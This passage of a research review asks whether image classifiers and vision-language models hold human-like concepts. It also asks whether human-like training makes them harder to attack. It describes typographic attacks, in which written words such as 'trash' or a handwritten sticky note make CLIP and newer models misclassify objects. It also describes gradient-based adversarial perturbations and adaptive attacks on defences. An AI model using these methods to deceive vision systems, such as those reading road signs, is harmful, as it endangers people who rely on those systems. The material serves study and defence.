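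3. *Inference.* The network draws correct conclusions about purpose and context, for instance that a stop sign printed on an advertisement doesn't tell drivers to stop.
4. *Stability.* The answer stays the same when irrelevant parts change, and changes when relevant parts do.

Murphy and Medin, who thought of concepts as small theories, would probably care most about inference. A prototype theorist could drop it.

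### Four ways to look

David Bau and colleagues at MIT introduced *network dissection* in 2017. They ran a network on thousands of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit (one filter's map of responses), they marked the places where it responded most strongly, and compared the marked area $M$ with the outlined area $L$ of each concept:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

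A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, so a unit labeled a "snow detector" may overlap only slightly with snow.

Bau's group later showed that a network used the units that dissection had found. In 2020 they dissected a network trained to recognise kinds of places and found units for things like snow and mountains, which nobody had labelled during its training. Switching off the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all kinds of places hardly changed. But dissection finds only concepts that somebody has outlined beforehand, and only if they correspond to single units.

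A concept might instead be a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, spread over many units. Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed a way to find such directions in 2018. They collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and ran both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier then learned to separate the two sets of outputs. The direction that points from the random pictures towards the concept, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, is the *concept activation vector* $v_C$. If $h(x)$ is the layer's output for picture $x$ and $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, the sensitivity of the label to the concept is

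$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla z_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

A positive value means a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". The method's summary score is the share of zebra pictures for which the value is positive.

This score shows that a concept has some influence on the label, but not whether it has enough to get the label right. In the toy network that learned to tell stop signs by their redness, the weight on redness was about 4.8 and the weight on the octagon about 0.96 when the lead for "stop" reached 5. Both weights are positive for every picture, so redness and octagons each score 100%, but the network still labels a sun-bleached stop sign a speed limit.

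Kim's group checked the method on networks they had trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, some of them wrong. They measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without them, and the sensitivity scores broadly matched the results. When people tried to judge the same reliance from heat maps of the important pixels, a more popular method, they were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

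Both methods require a researcher to think of the concept first. *Sparse autoencoders*, which Gorton and Lewis used to study feature overlap, instead produce a long list of features that a researcher then has to interpret. In 2025, Sonia Joseph and colleagues applied them to the vision part of CLIP, the network trained on pictures with captions. They found they could steer the network's output with 10 to 15% of the features. Suppressing some of the other features made the network less likely to mistake an object for the thing named by a word written on it. An autoencoder only approximates the layer it is trained on, though, so a concept missing from its list may still be in the network.

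With *concept bottleneck models*, researchers build the concepts in instead of searching for them. In a version that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, a network first scored 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then named the species from those scores alone. It got about 20% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the ordinary network got about 63% wrong and the bottleneck models about half. This is some evidence that reasoning through parts helps with irrelevant changes, though many errors remained.

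A version for stop signs might score "red", "octagonal" and "reads STOP", and an engineer could see which score was wrong. But the score labelled "octagonal" may not measure the sign's shape. Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that the attribute scores in such models often didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the picture. A sticker could also change the scores.

### A unit for Spider-Man

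The common-response test comes from work on epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, so it wasn't tracking a shape or a texture.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP. One unit near the end of CLIP's vision part responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". By comparison, a unit from an older network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

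Interpretable units like the Spider-Man one were common in that layer. The researchers inspected 50 of its units and judged 76% interpretable, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. They found units for emotions, seasons, countries and brands. One responded to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and campaign slogans, and more than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him.

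CLIP's training probably explains why these units exist. CLIP learned to match pictures to captions from the web, which name people, places and events that a picture may show only indirectly. Matching is easier if the vision part of the network also detects these subjects. Training a classifier on 1,000 fixed labels does not reward detecting them in the same way.

But Goh and colleagues warned against calling these "concept neurons", and their findings show why. The Spider-Man unit also responded to real spiders. The Trump unit also responded, more weakly, to his vice-president, and a unit for yellow responded to the words "banana" and "lemon". Goh and colleagues compared the units to topics, which seems right. Someone with the concept of Spider-Man knows that he is associated with spiders but isn't one, and a single number for "Spider-Man and related matters" can't represent that difference.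 Another unit responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling.

Not every concept has its own unit, either. CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, reports that the team never found a San Francisco unit. The information may be encoded as a direction across many units, or in a more complicated way.

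The units help to decide labels. The researchers built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 labels that could use only three of CLIP's units per label on average. The right label was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the pictures, which is low for a modern network but remarkably high for one using so few units per label. This shows that the units carry useful information. Stronger evidence that CLIP's answers depend on them comes from making the units respond when they shouldn't.

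### When the label on the object wins

If one unit responds to both a piggy bank and the string "$$$", then writing dollar signs on a picture should make the network classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI reports that this works on a photograph of a dog. Goh and colleagues called it a *typographic attack* and noted that a six-year-old could do it with pen and paper. It requires no calculus or access to the network.

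To measure how often it works, they printed a short text in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. With the word "trash", the network classified 95.4% of the pictures as "waste container", and with "shark", it classified 62.2% as "great white shark". "Meow" isn't the name of anything, but it produced "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. The network treated a word as evidence for whatever goes with that word, rather than simply copying it out.

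This result counts against the view that concepts protect a network. CLIP is better than older networks at responding alike to a thing and its name, and the attack works because of that ability. A person who sees "taxi" written on a clock also recognises both the object and the word, but knows that writing on an object doesn't change what it is.

Words can mislead people too. In the Stroop effect, which psychologists have studied since 1935, people are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They mostly get it right by taking longer, but CLIP can't do that, and it made a great many errors on the same task.

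Newer models do much better, but unevenly. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object sat beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase. The scenes covered 660 kinds of objects and 206 words or phrases, including "no left turn". As a control, they painted over the writing in the note's own colour, so that any difference must come from the word, not the paper. Each model then had to choose between the object and the word.

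| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a large version by OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so this version of CLIP followed the writing about two times out of three. The LLaVA models are vision-language models that use the same CLIP network for vision. The larger one is far harder to mislead, so its language part must be correcting many of CLIP's errors. But larger models aren't always harder to mislead. A 13-billion-parameter LLaVA did no better than the smallest, and a middle-sized Gemma did worse than a small one.

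The weakness also depends on the training pictures, so, as with shape bias, the same design can have it or largely lack it. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten networks that shared one smaller CLIP design but differed in their training data, and accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%.

The attack is easier when the written word is one of only two possible answers, so GPT-4o might make even fewer errors on an open question. However, nobody chose the words for a particular model, so these figures describe something closer to a distortion than to a worst case. Researchers were still proposing defences in August 2026, among them *QuISE* (2026).

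### Saying what a stop sign is for

A classifier can't take the inference test because it has no way to state a purpose. Vision-language models can take it, and any current one will answer that a stop sign requires drivers to halt and give way, and will probably add that stickers don't change this. Comiter's network couldn't do that in 2019. But a model can produce such an answer from text alone, so the answer is weak evidence about how the model processes an image of a sign.

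In a better test, interpreting a scene depends on understanding the purpose. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents 8,000 questions about real videos. Answering them often required working out what somebody was trying to do, or where things would be from another person's position. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 57.3% right. Eleven people averaged 90.6%, and the weakest got 84.8%.

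The human figure may be somewhat inflated because the people tested had also annotated the benchmark, and their first answers informed the discussion that settled the correct ones. Models newer than the tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 may have narrowed the gap. Another limitation is that the questions concern the aims of people's actions, not what objects are for.

Still, one follow-up experiment tested seeing separately from understanding. For each of 200 questions, Gu and colleagues wrote a simpler companion question about something in the same frames that a viewer had to see to answer the original. Six of seven models got 70.5% to 86.0% of the companion questions right, 32 to 51 percentage points better than on the originals. These models had often registered the necessary object but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

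### Five-legged pumas

Models can also fail in the opposite way, when strong associations with a familiar thing override what is in the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on altered pictures of familiar things. The pictures showed pumas with a fifth leg, birds with a third, the Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and flags with stars added or removed. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

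All five models answered every question correctly on a set of unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17.05% on the altered ones and 2.1% on animals with an extra leg. Across all the tasks, 75.7% of the answers would have been correct for the usual object. When asked whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs", or the equivalent for another subject, the models wrongly said yes about three times out of four. People with limited time got between about 45% and 96% right, and they could count legs almost perfectly in two seconds.

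The perfect score on the unaltered pictures is little evidence that the models counted the legs, because a model could also answer "four" from a learned association between pumas and four legs. Similarly, a model could label a picture of a cow correctly by recognising the grass.

The low score on the altered pictures has two possible explanations, however. A model might detect the fifth leg but answer from its prior knowledge of pumas, or it might miss the leg and count four. Both would produce the usual answer, so we can't tell from the 75.7% which happened. Poor counting certainly plays a part. Accuracy was only 22.4% on made-up grids of dots and tally marks, about which no model could have prior knowledge.

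Three further results favour the first explanation. A simple classifier that read the output of some models' vision parts correctly identified the number of legs 95.3% of the time, so that output contained the information. These must have been open models, since outsiders can't inspect the others. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, though this may also have made the object easier to see. Printing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. The effect is small, but a title doesn't make stripes harder to see, so it is hard to explain except by what the models have learned about Adidas.

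Telling the models to rely only on the image hardly helped. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but beyond that point it was associated with lower accuracy. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out during the study. Two models specially trained to count averaged 36%, about twice the average of the five leading models, which suggests that training can at least partly correct the problem.

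The same habit would help with a defaced stop sign, much as prior knowledge helped the viewer in the Bayesian example. A model that reports a normal stop sign whatever is stuck on it would almost always be right, but it would be wrong when the alteration matters, as with a panel reading "except right turn". Having the concept means being able to tell which alterations matter, and a model that ignores them all can't do that any better than one that is easily fooled by stickers.

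### Two halves that don't quite meet

Designers usually build a vision-language model by joining a trained vision network to a trained language model through an *adapter*, a small network that turns the vision network's numbers into numbers the language model can use. Gideoni and colleagues, at Oxford and Toronto, argued in October 2026 that information can reach the vision network but not the answer because the vision network and the language model organise information in ways that don't match.

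Let $v_i$ be the list of numbers that represents concept $i$ in the vision network, and $w_i$ the list that represents it in the language model. They proved that a linear adapter can turn every $v_i$ into the right $w_i$ if and only if, for all choices of multipliers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

If a zebra is exactly a horse plus stripes for the vision network, it also has to be a horse plus stripes for the language model for a linear adapter to align the two. To compare such relations, the researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts from a standard list of analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The text models ranked the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and the vision models less than 45%. The researchers concluded that no linear adapter can align the two kinds of model, and that larger models won't solve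 the problem because pictures and words contain different information.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. The condition requires relations among the vision vectors to hold in the language model, not the reverse. Most of the relations found in the paper hold in language but fail in vision. They are an obstacle to turning words into pictures, whereas the adapter turns pictures into words. The paper's example, that the caption "green" doesn't record the exact shade, has the same problem. Nobody can recover the shade from the caption, but writing the caption from the picture is easy.

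Their main experiment is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the theorem. It went like this:

1. They took a vision network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which recognised zebras, and a language model with 7 billion parameters, which could describe them in words.
2. From the captioned pictures used to join the two, they removed every example that mentioned a zebra or seemed to show one. They did the same for 14 other things, including pizzas, umbrellas and volcanoes, removing five at a time.
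3. They trained the joined model on what was left.
4. They showed it about 100 pictures of each missing thing and asked what was in the image.

The joined model named the missing thing in 21.5% of the pictures, compared with 87.3% for a model trained on all the examples. The joined model called one zebra a "black and white striped giraffe" and an umbrella a kite. In a much smaller model, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%, and more powerful adapters made almost no difference. The 21.5% figure may be too high, because stricter filtering of the training pictures cut accuracy by about half.

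So a model can have one part that recognises a thing and another that explains it, yet do neither reliably from a picture. In the zebra case, the model reported the stripes, and its language part still contained the information that zebras are striped and look like horses, but the model didn't connect the two as a person would have.

Even people need some experience for this. Patients who were blind from birth and gained sight through surgery couldn't at first pick out by eye an object they had just felt, but they could within days. The difference between people and networks may lie in how much experience they need, as it did with the handwritten characters.

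A commercial model is unlikely to fail on stop signs in exactly this way, since its training must include thousands of captioned pictures of them. The mismatch may still contribute to subtler errors. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 models that differed only in their vision part. Models whose two halves were more alike tended to do better on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures and on three other tests of simple visual failures, but this relation was almost absent on two tests of reasoning. Gideoni and colleagues concede that this is a correlation and that they haven't yet shown that repairing the mismatch would fix the failures.

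### Test by test

None of these researchers set out to test the concept of a stop sign, so any conclusion about it has to rely on results for pumas, piggy banks and ski resorts.

One test for a concept is whether the same unit in a network responds to a thing in photographs, drawings and writing. Some networks partly pass. CLIP has units that respond in all three cases, but they respond to topics more than to kinds of things. A stop sign is a poor subject for this test because the word is printed on it, so a unit that only detects the letters "STOP" would respond to the photograph, the drawing and the word. A fair version would cover the lettering or show the sign from behind.

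*Use.* Networks pass this test more clearly than the others. Switching off a few units removed one network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and writing "trash" on a picture changed CLIP's answer nearly every time. The responses researchers find inside networks do affect the networks' answers, though a network may use them in ways that no person would.

Current models easily pass tests of *inference* posed in words. With moving scenes, the best model that Gu and colleagues tested was right a little over half the time, and it was often wrong even after seeing everything it needed.

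*Stability.* Networks do worst on stability, although they have also improved the most on it. A handwritten note misled one version of CLIP two times out of three and GPT-4o about one time in thirty. A network also has to detect the changes that matter, and the models that missed a fifth leg were among the best of 2025.

Comiter's claim that a network knows only that certain patterns correspond to a label is therefore out of date for models like these. They contain a good deal of what a person knows about stop signs, but they don't reliably use it when interpreting an image. Stating a concept is a different ability from using it to recognize an object, so a model can correctly explain that a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign and then misread the next such sign it is shown.

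## Do more human-like networks resist attack better?

If networks are easy to fool because they don't recognise things as people do, a network that becomes more human-like should become harder to attack. A network trained only to withstand attacks might also become more human-like, but this prediction is weaker, since there may be inhuman ways of being robust. Most of the evidence concerns the weaker prediction, because researchers have had a fairly reliable way of making networks robust since 2017 and have only recently tried to make them human-like on purpose.

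### Training against an attacker

The reliable way is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a one-step version in 2014, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with turning it into a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the usual loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures. The expression inside the brackets is the largest loss an attacker can cause on a picture by choosing an allowed change $\delta$. Training picks the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. If no change is allowed, this is ordinary training.

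Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so the program approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical for CIFAR-10. In outline, the program does this with each training picture:

1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Work out how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value by 2 steps out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss.
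3. If a value is now more than 8 steps from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping its correct label.

The variant they used also includes the unaltered picture. With all this, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

In the toy example, an attacker can shift a sign's outline by 0.1 and the grain of its paint by 2. Ordinary training treats the two features alike, so each gets the same weight $w$. On a clean stop sign, where both features are +1, "stop" leads by $2w$. The worst attack lowers the outline to 0.9 and the grain to −1, which makes the lead $0.9w-w=-0.1w$, so the classifier gets every sign wrong.

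In adversarial training, the attacker reverses the grain on every picture, so each update lowers the grain's weight as long as it is above zero. If the weight drops below zero, the attacker pushes the grain the other way and the next update raises the weight, which therefore stays close to zero. The classifier relies on the outline, whose contribution the attacker can cut by only a tenth, and gets every sign right.

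Suppose that overhanging branches make the outline misleading on 5 signs in 100, while the grain is always right. An ordinary classifier can learn to rely on the grain and score 100% on clean signs. The adversarially trained one can't use the grain, so it scores 95%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* proved a similar result for a simple kind of artificial data. On this view, standard accuracy falls because the network has given up a useful feature that an attacker could exploit, not because the training program is defective.

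### The record and its price

RobustBench lists results on CIFAR-10 going back to Madry's network. The attacker may shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps.

| Training | Published | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not applicable | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (Madry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
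| Adversarial, larger network and extra pictures | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic pictures | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic pictures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress was quick at first and then slowed. In April 2026 the leaderboard still had nothing better than the 2024 network, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked that network first in June. Much of the improvement came with more training pictures, as one would expect if a shortage of data is part of the problem.

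A method called MeanSparse improved the record network's score against the standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, but not against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's features, which also interferes with the calculus that most attacks depend on. The modified network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but when testers substituted a smoother step while calculating the attack, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. A defence tested only against standard attacks may just be hard to calculate against. Even AutoAttack was a big improvement on earlier tests. When its inventors re-tested more than 50 defended networks, they often found the published accuracy too high by more than 10 percentage points.

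On ImageNet's larger pictures, researchers usually allow the attacker only 4 steps. Four strong networks in the study by Reznik and colleagues scored between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 photographs. The highest published figure seems to be about 71%, from a very large transformer trained adversarially in 2024 on more than a billion web pictures.

Papers on robust networks rarely state what the same design would score with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked this up for nearly all of 186 networks on RobustBench. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. For about half of the networks, Bunzel could find a figure only for a related design. Without those networks, the average drop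 on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, and the other averages hardly change. Only two networks scored higher than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

These averages include a lot of old networks. The ten most robust on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% on clean pictures, when ordinary networks of the designs they mostly use get about 95% or 96%. But the best of them trained on many millions of synthetic pictures, and an ordinary network might also have gained something from those, so the true price is probably higher than the 2 points or so that this suggests. A more direct comparison comes from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), which trained three sizes of one transformer both ways on ImageNet and put the loss at about 10%. (On the sample that Reznik and colleagues used, the robust versions are 6 to 7 points below the ordinary scores.)

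The robustness these networks gain is also rather narrow. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths each, on 16 defended networks. Against the worst of these attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing. A strip of tape also changes an image differently from a shift of 8 steps per pixel, so the record network's score of 73.71% gives little indication of how it would do on a taped sign.

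### People misread some of the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small and well-studied problem was still unsolved. They trained networks of eight sizes on sets of synthetic pictures that differed in size and quality, and fitted a formula to the losses. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $A$, $B$, $E$ and the exponents come from the fit. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and its training set grow. $E$ stays, however much anyone spends. Converted into accuracy, the remaining loss corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

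By the same formula, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. An extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude deserves little trust by itself, so the group also examined the pictures.

AutoAttack had made the record network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled those altered pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the originals. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered versions than on the originals, and each of them did at least 21% worse. They would have scored 90.46% on the whole set if they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures perfectly, which implies that they got about 64% of the 2,629 right. GPT-4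 got 44% of them right.

The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear image of an animal or vehicle from another class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Without the invalid pictures, the network's adversarial accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

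In images 32 pixels wide, changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps can evidently turn some pictures of horses into pictures of something else, so even an observer with a perfect concept of a horse couldn't score 100%.

The figure of 90% is much less certain than the existence of a ceiling. The human score of 90.46% comes from three colleagues who knew what the experiment was about, and they are a poor sample of people in general. Its close match to the formula's ceiling may be partly luck. The attack also targeted the network, which makes it only a transfer attack on the people, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that the numbers don't show how people would do under a direct attack. The list of invalid pictures is also specific to this network. An ordinary network can be fooled by changes that nobody would notice, so an attack can succeed without making the picture look like a different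 animal.

Gaziv and colleagues had already found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks change what people report. Here, people also make some of the mistakes that a very robust network still makes, which is the interesting result for Comiter's argument. This overlap alone does not show that robustness has given the network something like human judgement.

### Does robustness bring human judgement?

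The pictures that Reznik and colleagues showed to people test this because they were generated from scratch, not made by slightly altering existing images. To make each one, a search program varied the image generator's input and kept the changes that made one robust network more confident of, say, "lion" and another more confident of "race car". Ten people judged each picture.

The four networks used to make the pictures each matched people about half the time. Their average had to be about 50% because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, but any one network could have scored higher or lower. In a simulation where people judged as one of the networks did, with some human inconsistency, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The other three would then have had to average about 38%.

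So the result shows that none of the four networks was noticeably more human-like than the rest, but not how human-like they are as a group. The same limit applies to two findings that sound more damning, that agreement stayed near half on pictures where all ten viewers agreed and on choices people said they were certain of. One network in each pair has to be right and the other wrong, however sure the viewers are.

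The 17 other robust networks, which the search didn't target, are better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The most human-like network reached 73.2% agreement with people, and the networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time. If adversarial training had led them all to the same inhuman way of sorting pictures, they should have agreed with each other more than with people. Instead, each network seems to have its own oddities.

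The 14-point gap is probably larger than it would be on everyday pictures. The images came from a search for pictures on which robust networks disagree, and similar networks may well find the same images difficult. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people could have similar hidden weaknesses.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy weren't measurably closer to people, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest relation. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had brought the 17 closer to people at all. An earlier experiment with small pictures, by Tal Golan and two colleagues in 2020, suggests that it had. When an ordinary network and a robust one gave different answers, people tended to agree with the robust one.

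Adversarial training therefore seems to bring a network part of the way towards human judgement. Reznik and colleagues argue that it stops there because the training only specifies what the network should answer for images very close to each training photograph. It gives no direct guidance about where "lion" should end and "race car" begin in the space between photographs. The generated pictures lie in that space, yet people sort many of them consistently.

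### Does human-likeness bring robustness?

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) ran AutoAttack on 118 networks from Brain-Score and checked whether the networks' benchmark scores predicted their adversarial accuracy. Brain-Score is a public library that scores networks on 106 benchmarks of three types. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal responses with recordings from the visual areas of primate brains, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its performance on, for example, low-contrast pictures.

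| Average score on | Largest share of variance explained | Attack sizes with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 13% | all three |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 7.1% | smallest only |
| Engineering benchmarks | 27% | two smallest |

Thirteen per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, so knowing how brain-like a network is only slightly improves a guess about its robustness. Knowing how closely its answers match people's helps even less. This is a difficulty for Comiter's view, because matching people's answers is about as close as these benchmarks come to testing whether a network has human concepts. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with adversarial accuracy under stronger attacks.

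A few benchmarks predicted resistance to attack much better than the averages did. Hoak and colleagues describe the best ones as measuring selectivity for texture, but these are of two rather different kinds. Some compare a network with recordings from the first two visual areas of an animal looking at texture-like images. The others use pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, where a network scores well by following *shape*. So the networks that were harder to attack tended to process texture as early vision does and to prefer shape when shape and texture conflicted.

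This fits the idea that robust networks make less use of fine, fragile patterns, but it doesn't show that a preference for shape makes a network robust. Adversarial training tends to raise both shape bias and robustness, so a few adversarially trained networks in the sample could produce much of the correlation. The 106 benchmarks and three attack sizes also gave 318 correlations to choose from. A few would be high by chance, though perhaps not several with such a similar theme.

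The attacks were also very weak. The largest allowed a change of 1 step out of 255, whereas RobustBench allows 4 on ImageNet. The researchers chose small changes because larger ones would have reduced most of the networks' accuracy to zero, leaving nothing to compare. That was sensible, but it means that the "more robust" networks here were often still fragile and only withstood slightly larger changes than the others.

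### Building human structure in

A more direct test of the causal claim takes one network, makes it more human-like, and attacks it before and after.

Some of the early attempts imitated the brain. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained networks to organise pictures partly as neural recordings did. In 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed simulation of the brain's first visual area at the front of a network. Both groups reported better resistance to attack. But Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven networks of the second kind from their study because AutoAttack wouldn't run on them properly, and they suspect that the earlier results overstated the robustness. (They may be right, though a failed attack isn't evidence that a better one would succeed.)

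In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues trained networks using human judgements about which parts of a picture matter for recognising the object in it. The judgements came from an online game in which people marked those parts of ImageNet photographs with a mouse. The data therefore showed what people chose to point out, which isn't quite the same as where they looked. For each picture, the training program computed a map of the pixels to which the network's score was most sensitive, and added a penalty to the usual loss for any mismatch between this map and the human one. The penalty would apply to a network that identified a stop sign by the trees behind it, even when its label was correct.

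The group had compared 84 existing networks and found that the most accurate ones were becoming less like people in this respect. With the new penalty, networks matched the human maps better and also labelled ordinary photographs more accurately. The group did not test adversarial accuracy in the 2022 paper.

In a 2023 follow-up, Drew Linsley and colleagues did attack such networks. They measured the smallest change that flipped a network's label and where in the picture that change fell. It took larger changes to fool networks trained on the human maps, and these changes fell more on the parts people consider important, so a person would be more likely to notice them. This is the most direct support in this line of work for Comiter's causal claim, because making the networks more human-like made them harder to fool.

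The attack was a standard one, however, and an adaptive one would be preferable here because sensitivity maps are made from the network's gradients, and most white-box attacks follow gradients. Training that reshapes the gradients could make those attacks less efficient without reducing the number of small harmful changes that a different search could find. An attack that works by trial and error, without gradients, would be a useful check.

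Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, used judgements of similarity. People had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. If $s_{ab}$ is how similar a network's internal responses to pictures $a$ and $b$ are, the probability that it keeps $a$ and $b$ together and rejects $c$ is

$$P(c\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}}+e^{s_{ac}}+e^{s_{bc}}}$$

For example, a network might have to pick the odd one out of a stop sign, a yield sign and a red balloon. If it relies heavily on colour, it might give the stop sign and the balloon a similarity of 2, the two signs 1, and the yield sign and the balloon 0 (these numbers are invented). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a 67% probability that the network picks the yield sign and only a 24% probability that it picks the balloon. Most people would probably pick the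 balloon. Training the network on people's choices raises the similarity between the two signs and lowers the similarity between the stop sign and the balloon, which is based on their colour.

There were far too few human judgements to retrain a large network on them alone, so the researchers fitted one network, the teacher, to the human choices. They used it to label a huge number of new triplets and trained other networks to reproduce those labels. After this training, the networks matched human judgements more closely, including on new comparisons that ranged from fine distinctions to very broad ones. They also learned new categories from fewer examples.

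Their robustness to shifts away from the training distribution also improved. The tests included unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes and the difficult natural photographs of ImageNet-A. None of these tests used a perturbation computed against the network, so the results don't show whether these networks resist white-box attacks, adaptive or otherwise.

There is little reason to expect this kind of training to stop such attacks by itself. It changes how the network relates whole pictures to each other, moving signs closer to other signs and farther from balloons. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require the network's response to a stop sign to stay the same when every pixel shifts by two steps. Adversarial training mostly leaves unchanged how pictures relate to each other, which is where Reznik and colleagues found that their robust networks differed from people.

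Comiter's "concept" seems to require both telling objects apart and ignoring small changes, since someone who knows what a stop sign is can tell it from a balloon and still recognize it with specks of dirt on it. One could train the same network on people's odd-one-out choices and, as a control, on the same choices shuffled at random, each with and without adversarial training. An attacker who knows how the networks were made would then attack all four versions. If networks are fragile because they lack the concept, the versions trained on the real choices should resist better than those trained on the shuffled ones.

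## What happens on roads and battlefields, where someone wants the system to fail?

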